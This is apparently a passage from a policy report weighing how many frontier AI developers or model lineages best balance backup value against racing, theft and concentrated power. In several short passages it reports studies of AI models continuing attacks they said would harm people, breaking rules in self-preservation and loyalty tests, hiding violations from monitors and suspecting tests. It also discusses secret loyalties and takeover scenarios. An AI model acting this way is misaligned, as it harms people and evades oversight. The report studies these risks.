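| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
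| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models attempted the attack at least once, including models from both companies. But the rates differ as much among Anthropic's models as between the two companies. A customer worried about Mythos 5 would have gained more by moving to Opus 5.5 than to GPT-6 Astra. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attempted the attack, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring because it mostly held back when an attack looked impractical.

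These rates don't show whether the models misbehaved in the same exercises. If their choices were independent, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra would both have attacked in about 19% of exercises. The true figure could be anything from 0% to 32%.

The models' suspicions about the test make the comparison harder. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, which could explain part of their improvement.

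Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident with seven models. Six of them, from both companies, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. The researchers suspect that training rewards models too strongly for completing tasks, though their evidence is indirect. Rival developers use similar rewards, so separate ownership would give little protection against such a fault. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) makes the same point about misalignment in general, and recommends that developers explain why they don't expect a problem seen in another company's model to occur in their own.

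*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) covers models from more developers. Mainstream models broke the rules in 75% of runs in a loyalty test and 73% of runs in a self-preservation test. How they broke the rules varied with the model's family and ability. In the loyalty test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured roundabout violations that hid what they were doing. A monitor designed around one company's model might therefore miss the same fault in another's.

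Safeguards against misuse differ more clearly between companies. In CAISI's 2025 tests, a common jailbreak worked far more often on DeepSeek's most secure model than on American ones. Developers can evidently make different choices about what their models refuse, even when those models share other weaknesses.

### Rare and severe failures

Ordinary tests are too small to measure the overlap between rare failures. If a model fails disastrously in one case in 10,000, a test with 14,000 questions will catch one or two such failures. To estimate how often a second model fails on the same cases, testers would need about 100 failures, and so about a million cases. They would also have to recognise each failure.

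Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But the method misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it cannot show that a pair is free of shared errors.

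In theory, models trained on the same data should share some rare failures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a small group of people that may be missing from the training data. Suppose each example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from the group, and five developers all train on the same 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the group is missing, in which case all five models may fail its members. If each developer collects its own 1,000 examples, the chance that all five miss the group is 0.7%.

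A single developer with 5,000 examples would also have a 0.7% chance of missing the group. More separate data makes this kind of failure less likely, whoever collects it. Real training sets are much larger, but some dangerous situations may be missing from all of them because they have never happened.

### How much a second developer adds, and a fifth

Across several tasks, error correlations between models mostly fall between about 0.25 and 0.6:

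| Study | Models | Task | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Up to 67, from 21 providers | Science, programming and mathematics | 0.25, 0.27 and 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open-weight models, different families | Judging claims | 0.26–0.35 |
| Kohli | 9, from 7 families | Judging sentences | 0.33–0.39 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 small models | Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 |

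The first row comes from Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which includes recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last row comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). Spiro's higher figures are outside the range, but his measure counts unpredictable events as shared errors.

Kohli used a standard formula in which *n* models with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent models. His nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The table below applies this formula, and the one for joint failure, to models that each fail in 10% of cases.

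| Error correlation | Both of two models fail | Second also fails when the first does | Opinions the second model adds | Opinions the fifth model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% | 0.25 | 0.04 |

A second developer's model therefore gives about a quarter to three fifths as much protection against ordinary errors as an independent model would. The two models are 1.6 to 3 times less likely to fail together than a single model is to fail, compared with 10 times if they were independent. A fifth model adds only about a sixth to a third as much protection as the second.

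A second model provides much of its benefit even if it comes from the same developer as the first. In a smaller set of 15 models, Chen found that failures had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of easier tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. If each model failed 10% of the time, choosing a second model from another family instead of the same one would lower the joint failure rate from 5.8% to 5.1% on the easier tests, and by only 0.2 percentage points on the harder one.

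A fifth model may add even less than the formula suggests, because there are some questions that all the models get wrong. All 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as he predicted from the correlations between pairs. Some of these may be marking errors, since the best model scored only 84% on a test that leading models had nearly mastered by 2025. But Chen found a similar pattern on 79 science questions, where every model failed on the same ten when given no answer options. There were no such shared failures in multiple-choice form, where one of many models can guess correctly.

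A fifth model can also make a group worse if it is weaker than the others and has an equal vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. On 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

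These averages describe the models that exist now. A fifth developer with its own data and an unusual method could do more to reduce shared failures than a second developer that copies the first. But a developer entering late has strong reasons to learn from the leaders' models.

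## Would a single project avoid these costs?

A single project would avoid most of the duplicated spending, the thin spread of safety staff and the race between companies in the same country. It might not slow the race with China, and it would put the most capable AI under one management, with no domestic rival to check it. For that reason Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, judged that merging would probably do more harm than good, though they were very unsure.

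### The case for merging

A merged developer would have less reason to hurry because it would have no domestic rival to beat to market. It could also put its safety specialists on shared problems, and it would have one laboratory to defend instead of five.

Pooling five developers' chips could put the merged project up to eleven months ahead of where OpenAI would be alone. A developer with a long lead can pause at a dangerous point, study its model for some months and resume without being overtaken. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI is rapidly improving itself. A monopoly could also ban the most dangerous uses of AI and develop less harmful ones first.

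Fewer models also mean fewer chances that at least one has a catastrophic flaw. This is a strong argument for merging the developers if one flawed model can do irreparable damage, but a weak one if other models can help contain the flawed model.

### Who has argued for it

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come closer to proposing a merger than any other head of a leading company. At Davos in January 2026, he said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). People call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory funded jointly by many governments.

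By July Hassabis was asking for something milder. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that he wanted an industry-funded standards body overseen by the federal government. His plan would leave the companies separate, as would Dario Amodei's proposal for a federal agency that could block a model's release and Sam Altman's for an American-led forum to certify countries and companies.

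Altman discussed merging the main AI laboratories when he spoke to OpenAI's staff in October, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. He described three routes to governing superintelligence: an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a merger of the laboratories (the "Demis plan"), and one company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He preferred the inspectorate and rejected the third route, but said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind in the meantime.

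Forethought's note proposes the most concrete plan, an "Intelsat for AGI" modelled on the organisation that governments set up to run communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found it and ban frontier training anywhere else on their territory. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone, but major decisions would need the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Every founder could shut down the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

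This plan would not save money. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. AGI would arrive sooner, which the note accepts in exchange for more control over when to stop.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, also set out a scenario for a joint project. He warned that the label "CERN for AI" covers many designs, which could turn out very differently.

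Politicians have mostly discussed public ownership, which need not involve a merger. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax, payable in shares, that would give the public half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Fortune, 2026). *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) goes further and argues for nationalisation, but only if investors abandon the two companies. Each company could keep its own lineage under either plan. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, warned against nationalisation, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

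### Why merging may not end the race

Hadshar and Davidson, in a Forethought analysis published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, expected that merging Western projects into one would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project can still compete. Regulation could also restrain separate companies. Competition sometimes improves safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

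A single American project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Speeding up early could lengthen the American lead, which would let the project slow down later and take more care. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal model weights or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive.

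Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China, and merging its developers adds the full 11 months from pooled chips, for a lead of 18 months. If China gains six months by merging its own developers, the lead falls to 12 months. If bureaucracy then sets the American project back eight months, the lead is four months, shorter than before the merger.

Even a long lead reduces danger only if the project uses it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson pointed out that a government that merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. That pressure already exists without a merger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American developers and officials feared a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead.

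Some supporters of merging hope that a single project would be slower, and point to nuclear fusion, where progress stalled after governments concentrated their money on one type of reactor. Others reply that fusion stalled because it needed better magnets and materials, and that governments concentrated their money because fusion was so difficult. If a merger slowed AI, it would reduce the danger from rapid progress but use up the lead over China, so supporters cannot count on both the added safety and the lead.

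### Concentrated power

Concentrated power is a cost of having few developers, and Hadshar and Davidson thought it tipped the balance against merging. They described three ways in which a single project would gain power over everyone else:

- It would have no domestic competitor with the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
- It would have less reason to sell its best models widely and cheaply, so the rest of society would have weaker AI than the project itself.
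- It would work more closely with the US government, so neither would be as able to restrain the other.

The greatest danger they saw was a coup. Someone inside the project could train its models to have a secret loyalty to one person or group. If four rival developers examined a model, and each had an independent 30% chance of detecting such a loyalty, the chance that at least one would detect it is 76%. After a merger, the public would have to rely on the project's own staff and government testers to detect it.

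A merged project could have safeguards, such as limits on lobbying, public reports on its models' abilities, and a duty to let many companies sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that these would hold, because a project that had become very powerful might ignore them. With no rivals to take its customers, a monopoly that hoarded its best model would only be breaking a rule, which its government could change.

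The international version is meant to solve this problem by giving several countries a veto over major decisions. Democratic governments that fear one another are likely to insist on checks. But the note that proposes this version still lists abuse of power among the main concerns, along with bureaucracy and poor decisions.

Power over AI is already concentrated. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) observed that a few closed laboratories hold the best models, the largest computing clusters and many of the best researchers, while universities have almost no access to systems built on their own research. Merging these laboratories into a single project would therefore remove the few checks that remain in the market.

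### How likely is an AI takeover?

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends heavily on their estimate of the chance that AI systems will escape human control. They put that chance below 10% and doubted that merging projects would reduce it much. Critics reply that it matters little who runs a project if its AI takes over anyway, and that nobody wants more independent owners of other weapons of mass destruction.

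Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 8% and merging the projects would halve it. If a takeover and a permanent dictatorship are equally bad, merging is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of dictatorship by less than 4 percentage points. If the takeover risk were 40%, the limit would be 20 points.

Events since the analysis came out have weakened one of its premises. Hadshar and Davidson thought regulation could feasibly curb racing among Western companies, though they said they might be wrong about this. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on the speed of development. But developers have copied some of each other's precautions, as Hadshar and Davidson expected.

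They also rejected the idea that merging is inevitable. Rising training costs push towards fewer developers, but a second one can survive if the market's revenue is more than double the cost of competing in it. If AGI brings in $100 billion and costs each developer $40 billion to develop, two developers that split the revenue equally each make a profit of $10 billion.

### Arrangements in between

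Governments and developers could remove some of the costs without a full merger. The table applies the report's earlier examples to several arrangements. In these examples, there are 200 safety specialists in total, and each developer needs 25 of them for routine work. Each laboratory has an independent 5% yearly risk of theft. Under the shared base model, each company needs 15 specialists for its own version, and the shared project employs the rest.

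| Arrangement | Safety projects of 20 people | Yearly chance of at least one theft | Separately trained base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate developers | 0 | 23% | 5 |
| Five that pool their free safety staff | 3 | 23% | 5 |
| Five private developers and one public | 0 | 26% | 6 |
| Three licensed developers | 6 | 14% | 3 |
| Two licensed developers | 6 | 10% | 2 |
| One shared base model, five companies | 5 | 5–26% | 1 |
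| One project | 8 | 5% | 1 |

**A shared base model.** Hadshar and Davidson suggested limiting a central project to pre-training and safety testing. The project would have to give several private companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt and sell. If five companies have equal research budgets and each spends half on pre-training, replacing that work with a project that spends as much on pre-training as one company did would save 40% of the total.

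The companies would no longer race to train larger base models, but they would still compete in post-training. That competition could be intense, since post-training alone can greatly improve a model, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The risk of theft stays at 5% if the companies do this work on the project's servers, but rises to 26% if each keeps its own copy of the weights.

Much of the independence disappears when companies build their products on the same base model, because every product inherits whatever is missing from its training data and any flaw an intruder plants there. The companies can still train their versions to refuse different requests and behave differently. The loss may be small on ordinary test questions, since Chen found that models from different families already fail together almost as often as models from the same family. It is greater for a hidden flaw in the base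 model, because no company would have a product without it.

**Two or three licensed developers.** Licensing saves the whole research budget of each developer that closes, but loses any original ideas that developer would have had. Three developers could run six of the eight safety projects that a merger would allow, but they would still race. In Gan's main scenario, going from five labs to three lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 81% to 75%.

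The conditions attached to the licences could matter more than the number issued. Hadshar and Davidson suggested requiring a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable model. If that body also held three labs to a common speed limit, the probability in Gan's scenario would fall to 6%, the same as for a single lab. Up to three independent lineages would survive, provided the licensed developers did not copy one another. The public would still have some protection against a secret loyalty, but two or three sellers could keep prices high more easily than a larger number could.

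**A public developer beside the private ones** adds to most of the costs. *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the European think tank CFG, would have EU countries fund a public laboratory together because the investment is too large for any one of them. CFG estimated that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. That is roughly a million H100 equivalents, or about what Meta had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was quadrupling every year, so a laboratory of that size would soon fall behind without further large investments.

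A public developer can justify its cost by being different from private ones. Its funders could tell it to collect its own data and try methods that private companies neglect, and it would not need to copy the leaders to win customers. It could therefore add more independence than another private company. It would also put less pressure on other developers if it did not try to be first. The European plan is ambiguous about whether it would, since Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, presented it as a way to become "a global leader in AI innovation".

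Separate developers could share safety and security work. This would keep nearly all of their independence, because each company would still train its own models. They could run joint safety projects and share security standards and warnings about attacks. But they would still pay for five sets of training runs and compete to release first. Using the same methods can also lead them all to miss the same problem.

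OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have begun to try this. They plan to launch a frontier standards body in late 2026 or early 2027, but according to 虎嗅网 they disagree about whether the body should test models itself or leave that to others. Antitrust law is another obstacle because it limits agreements between competitors. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Amodei had asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" the companies' cooperation on safety.

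Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, suspected that the companies mainly want to stop competing with each other and gain protection from China. This is a reasonable suspicion about an agreement on prices or release dates, which could raise profits whether or not it made anyone safer. It is much less convincing about agreements to share test results or warnings about break-ins, which leave the companies free to compete for customers.

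## How many lineages are worth their cost?

Two lineages are best in a simple calculation where harm occurs only if all lineages fail together and each added lineage makes the race somewhat more dangerous. If a single failure is enough to cause the harm, one lineage is best. The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate the real danger, but they help identify which assumptions the answer depends on.

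### When every lineage has to fail

Suppose each lineage has a 10% chance of failing dangerously in a given year, and half of that chance comes from causes that make all lineages fail at once. With one lineage, the risk of harm is 10%. With two, the beta-factor formula gives 5% + (5%)², or about 5.3%, and with three it gives 5.0%. The second lineage removes 4.75 percentage points of risk and the third removes 0.24, and adding more can't bring the risk below the 5% that comes from shared causes.

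*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar floor exists in a different statistical model, where every pair of AI models has the same positive correlation. Even the best way of combining their answers leaves some error, however many models are combined. Making the lineages less alike reduces the risk more than adding more of them. If the shared portion of the two lineages' failures drops from 50% to 25%, the risk falls from 5.3% to 3.1%.

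The same limit applies to layers of protection around a single model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and harm requires all of them to fail, the risk is one in ten billion. But if half of their failures have a shared cause, the risk is 5%, five times that of the single technique.

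Now suppose that each extra lineage also intensifies the race and raises every lineage's chance of failing by a fifth. Each lineage's chance is then 12% with two lineages, 14.4% with three and 20.7% with five.

| Lineages | All must fail, no race effect | All must fail, with race effect | Any one suffices, no race effect | Any one suffices, with race effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
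| Two | 5.3% | 6.4% | 14.8% | 17.6% |
| Three | 5.0% | 7.2% | 19.3% | 27.3% |
| Four | 5.0% | 8.6% | 23.5% | 39.0% |
| Five | 5.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 52.5% |

If all must fail, two lineages are best once the race effect is included, and five are slightly worse than one.

The second lineage can do a lot of damage through the race and still be worth having. It pays unless it raises every lineage's chance of failing by more than about 83%, from 10% to 18.3%. This limit depends heavily on how many failures are shared:

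| Share of failures with a common cause | Largest rise in the chance of failing at which a second lineage still pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 216% |
| 25% | 154% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 90% | 11% |

A third lineage is worth adding only if it raises each lineage's chance of failing by much less than a second could. If two lineages each have a 12% chance of failing, the third must raise that chance by less than about 6%. If half of failures are shared, two lineages are best when each extra one raises the chance of failing by between 5% and 83%, and three are best when the rise is between about 0.2% and 5%.

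### When one failure is enough

The last two columns of the table change only the rule for harm, which reverses the answer. Every added lineage now raises the risk, even without a race, because it is one more thing that can go wrong. Supporters of a single project sometimes compare this to drawing balls from an urn that contains a few deadly ones, where the safest policy is to draw as rarely as possible and inspect each ball first.

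Under this rule, similarity between lineages lowers the risk instead of raising it. Without a race effect, five lineages that share none of their failures have a 41% risk of at least one failure. The risk falls to 27.6% if they share half their failures and to 13.9% if they share 90%. A developer that collects its own data and invents its own methods is therefore a better backup, but it adds more danger where one failure is enough.

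A weak second lineage shows the difference between the rules. Suppose the first lineage fails 10% of the time and the second 30%, with 5 percentage points of each coming from shared causes. Both fail 6.3% of the time, so this poor backup provides most of the protection of a good one. But the chance that at least one fails is 34%.

In general, if *n* lineages each fail with probability *p* and a share *β* of failures has a common cause, the two risks are:

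All fail: *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

At least one fails: *βp* + 1 − (1 − (1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

### Which dangers follow which rule

An error that another model could catch does harm only if that model misses it too. But the models' answers still have to be combined, and this step can fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to three AI agents that decide by majority vote, and points out that adding agents cannot compensate for a faulty vote. With the illustration's figures and no race effect, at least two of three lineages fail together 5.7% of the time. If the voting system also fails 1% of the time, the total risk is 6.7%. The tests in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* showed that a majority can also outvote a model that has the right answer.

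If one supplier has an outage, the others can take over its work, provided they have enough spare computing power. The total spare capacity needed to cover the loss of any one supplier falls as the number of suppliers rises, which is one of the better arguments for having more than two lineages. If two suppliers each serve half the market, each needs enough spare capacity to double its output, for a total equal to 100% of demand. If five suppliers each serve a fifth, each needs only a quarter more than it normally uses, for a total of 25%.

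**A stolen model** fits the other rule. A thief needs only one, and the remaining laboratories' good security does nothing to get it back.

**A runaway model**, one that escapes its developer's control, could fit either rule. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that which rule applies depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If attack is much easier, a single misaligned AI might do immense damage or take over. If defence is at least as easy and enough of the other AIs are well aligned, they can contain the misaligned one and people can shut it down.

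If people can contain faulty models only when sound lineages outnumber faulty ones, the best number of lineages changes to three, and two becomes the worst choice in the table. With two lineages, a single failure prevents containment, so the risk with the race effect is 17.6%. The risk is 8.7% with three lineages, 12.6% with four and 11.3% with five.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* also predicts that racing will matter less when no single AI can dominate, because a developer that arrives a few months late loses only some market share. If so, a second lineage is a useful backup and the race effect is small when defence is strong, but when attack is strong, one failure is enough to cause disaster and developers have more reason to hurry. The essay warns, however, that competition among many AIs might gradually make even well-aligned ones less aligned.

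It can also be enough for one developer to succeed. Suppose each developer has a 40% chance of finding a reliable way to align advanced AI, and half of the 60% chance of failure comes from causes that would make every developer fail. The chance that nobody succeeds is then 60% with one developer, 39% with two, 33% with three and 30% with five. The third developer reduces this chance by more than in the main illustration because each developer is more likely to fail. The successful developer must still be willing to share a valuable secret, and its rivals must recognise the method and adopt it.

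### When both kinds of failure are possible

A real lineage can be unavailable or wrong when people need it, and it can also do damage itself. Reliability engineers have a similar problem with relays, which can stick open or closed. When several relays are wired in parallel, the current is blocked only if all of them stick open, but it cannot be shut off if any one of them sticks closed.

According to Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976), Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the best number of backup units for systems with two types of failure. Suppose each relay in a parallel circuit independently has a 10% chance of sticking open and a 1% chance of sticking closed. The circuit fails 11% of the time with one relay, 3.0% with two, 3.1% with three and 4.9% with five. Two relays are best, even though this example includes no effects of racing.

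For AI, the answer also depends on how bad each kind of failure is. Suppose every lineage has, besides its 10% chance of an ordinary dangerous failure, an independent 0.1% chance a year of a runaway that nobody can stop. The race raises both chances by a fifth. A second lineage then lowers the chance of joint failure by 3.6 percentage points and raises the chance of a runaway by 0.14 points. It is worth having unless a runaway would be more than about 26 times as harmful as all lineages failing together. People who agree on every other number can still disagree about the second lineage, because some think a runaway could end human civilisation and will put the ratio far higher than 26, while others consider a runaway nearly impossible and will put its probability far below 0.1%.

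### Money, staff and security

Suppose a second lineage costs $20 billion a year, slightly more than OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. It lowers the risk of a joint failure from 10% to 6.4%, and that reduction alone justifies the cost if such a failure would do more than about $550 billion of harm. The public usually pays much less than the full cost, because customers and investors pay for the models.

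A follower that copies the leader might cost $600 million. If it shares 90% of its failures with the leader and has no effect on the race, it removes about one percentage point of risk. That is worth the money if a joint failure would cost more than about $60 billion. But if the follower raises both lineages' chance of failing by a fifth, the risk is 10.8%, which is higher than it would be without the follower.

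The backup could be something simpler than another frontier lineage. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) calls maintaining several diverse and robust models a heavy burden, and suggests that a simpler system based on fixed rules could run beside a neural network. In the illustration, a backup that fails 30% of the time but has no effect on the race gives a risk of 6.3%, slightly lower than the 6.4% with a second frontier lineage. Fixed rules are an attractive option for checking payments or machine controls, but can do much less to check legal advice.

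Like the race, spreading safety staff more thinly makes each lineage more likely to fail. If it adds another 10% for each extra lineage, the risk is 7.0% with two, 8.8% with three and 11.5% with four. The 83% limit for the second lineage applies to the combined effect of the race and thinner staffing.

A theft from any one laboratory is enough to cause harm. If each laboratory has an independent 5% yearly risk of theft, adding a second laboratory with its own lineage raises the chance of at least one theft by 4.75 percentage points and lowers the chance that all lineages fail together by 3.6 points. The second lineage is therefore worth adding only if a theft would do less than about three quarters as much harm as all lineages failing together. Adding a third lineage increases both the risk of theft and the risk of joint failure.

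### Which numbers have evidence behind them

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous failure | 10% a year | Guess |
| Share of failures with a common cause | 50% | Measurements of ordinary errors; a guess for severe failures |
| Effect of each extra lineage on the race | 20% | Guess |
| Cost of a frontier lineage | $20 billion a year | Company accounts |
| Effect of thinner safety staffing | 10% | Guess |
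| Chance of theft | 5% a year | Guess |

Of the inputs that concern risk, the shared portion has the best evidence. Measured correlations between rival models' errors are mostly 0.25 to 0.6, which corresponds to a shared portion of about 27% to 63% when each model fails 10% of the time. At the low end of that range, a second lineage is worth having unless it raises each model's chance of failing by more than 148%. At the high end, the limit is 54%. However, these correlations were measured on models answering questions and making forecasts, and severe failures may overlap more or less than those errors do.

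The race effect is much less certain. Fernández Domingos and Han found that people took more risks after a rival did, but each player had exactly one rival. In other industries, an extra competitor has sometimes increased risk and sometimes reduced it. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe rises from 6% with one lab to 53% with two, far beyond any limit at which a second lineage would be worthwhile.

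The race effect also depends on what the developers do. In one possible equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Two such developers would stay close in ability, which would also make each a better backup for the other.

### Published answers

Most published research on this question considers either the danger of a race, as the race models do, or the value of a backup, as the engineering and economic models do, but not both.

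Gan's scenario favours a single lab, but a common rule can reduce risk more than closing one lab. A rule that delayed three labs by at most 12 months would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, whereas closing one and letting the other two race would lower it to 53%.

His model also gives a reason to prefer two labs to four if developers have to rely on voluntary restraint, because a small slowdown by one lab is more likely to spread when there are fewer labs. Its rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of labs. That threshold is zero for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. Below it, rivals speed up if they can.

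Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not estimate their critical number of firms for today's industry. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. The article adds that a public project that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more cautious. On this view, six lineages could be safer than five if the sixth's owner were not trying to win the race.

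AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* gives the case for a single leading company, provided that it has a clear lead and cares about safety. A leading company that didn't care about safety might use its lead to do less testing. *AI centralization and the one ring* objects that a single project with decisive power would disempower everyone else, whatever its intentions. The illustration leaves out this second objection.

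Forethought does not name a best number, and thinks that making either a single project or several work well is more useful than pushing for one arrangement. The illustration gives this view some support. With two lineages and the race effect, cutting the shared portion of failures from 50% to 25% lowers the risk from 6.4% to 3.8%, whereas adding or removing a lineage raises it.

### Keeping a developer and adding one

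Hardly anyone chooses the number of lineages. Founders decide whether to start a company, investors decide whether to keep funding it, and governments decide whether to approve a merger or subsidise a newcomer. Each decision changes the number by one, and removing a lineage does not simply undo the effects of adding it.

Suppose each of three lineages has a 14.4% chance of failing, for a joint risk of 7.2%. If one closes and the others relax, and each one's chance of failing drops to 12%, the joint risk falls to 6.4%. If the others carry on as before, it rises to 7.7%. Closing the third lineage helps only if it makes each of the others at least 6% less likely to fail. That is uncertain, because the survivors can hire its researchers and rent its chips.

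An existing developer has also paid for its past training runs. If it stops training new models, the developer or a buyer can keep its last model running as a backup. This costs far less than continuing to compete and adds little to the race, but the backup will gradually fall behind and its weights will still need protection.

A new developer has to spend for years before it provides any insurance, and it provides less if it catches up by copying the leaders. In the illustration, saving a second lineage that is about to close keeps the risk at 6.4% instead of letting it rise to 10%. Adding a fourth lineage raises the risk from 7.2% to 8.6%. Most real proposals resemble the second case, because three developers are already at the frontier and about ten are within a year of it.

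Governments should look at how the models fail before deciding which developers to keep. Tieman and Markou warn that counting providers can overstate the diversity of a group of models. In an extreme example from Kim and colleagues, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

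A merger between two such developers would lose almost no insurance and might slow the race, but one between developers whose models fail on different questions would lose much more, even if both companies were small. Spiro suggests that regulators could require a diversity assessment when several organisations use AI to judge the same risks. Competition authorities could ask for a similar assessment before approving a merger.
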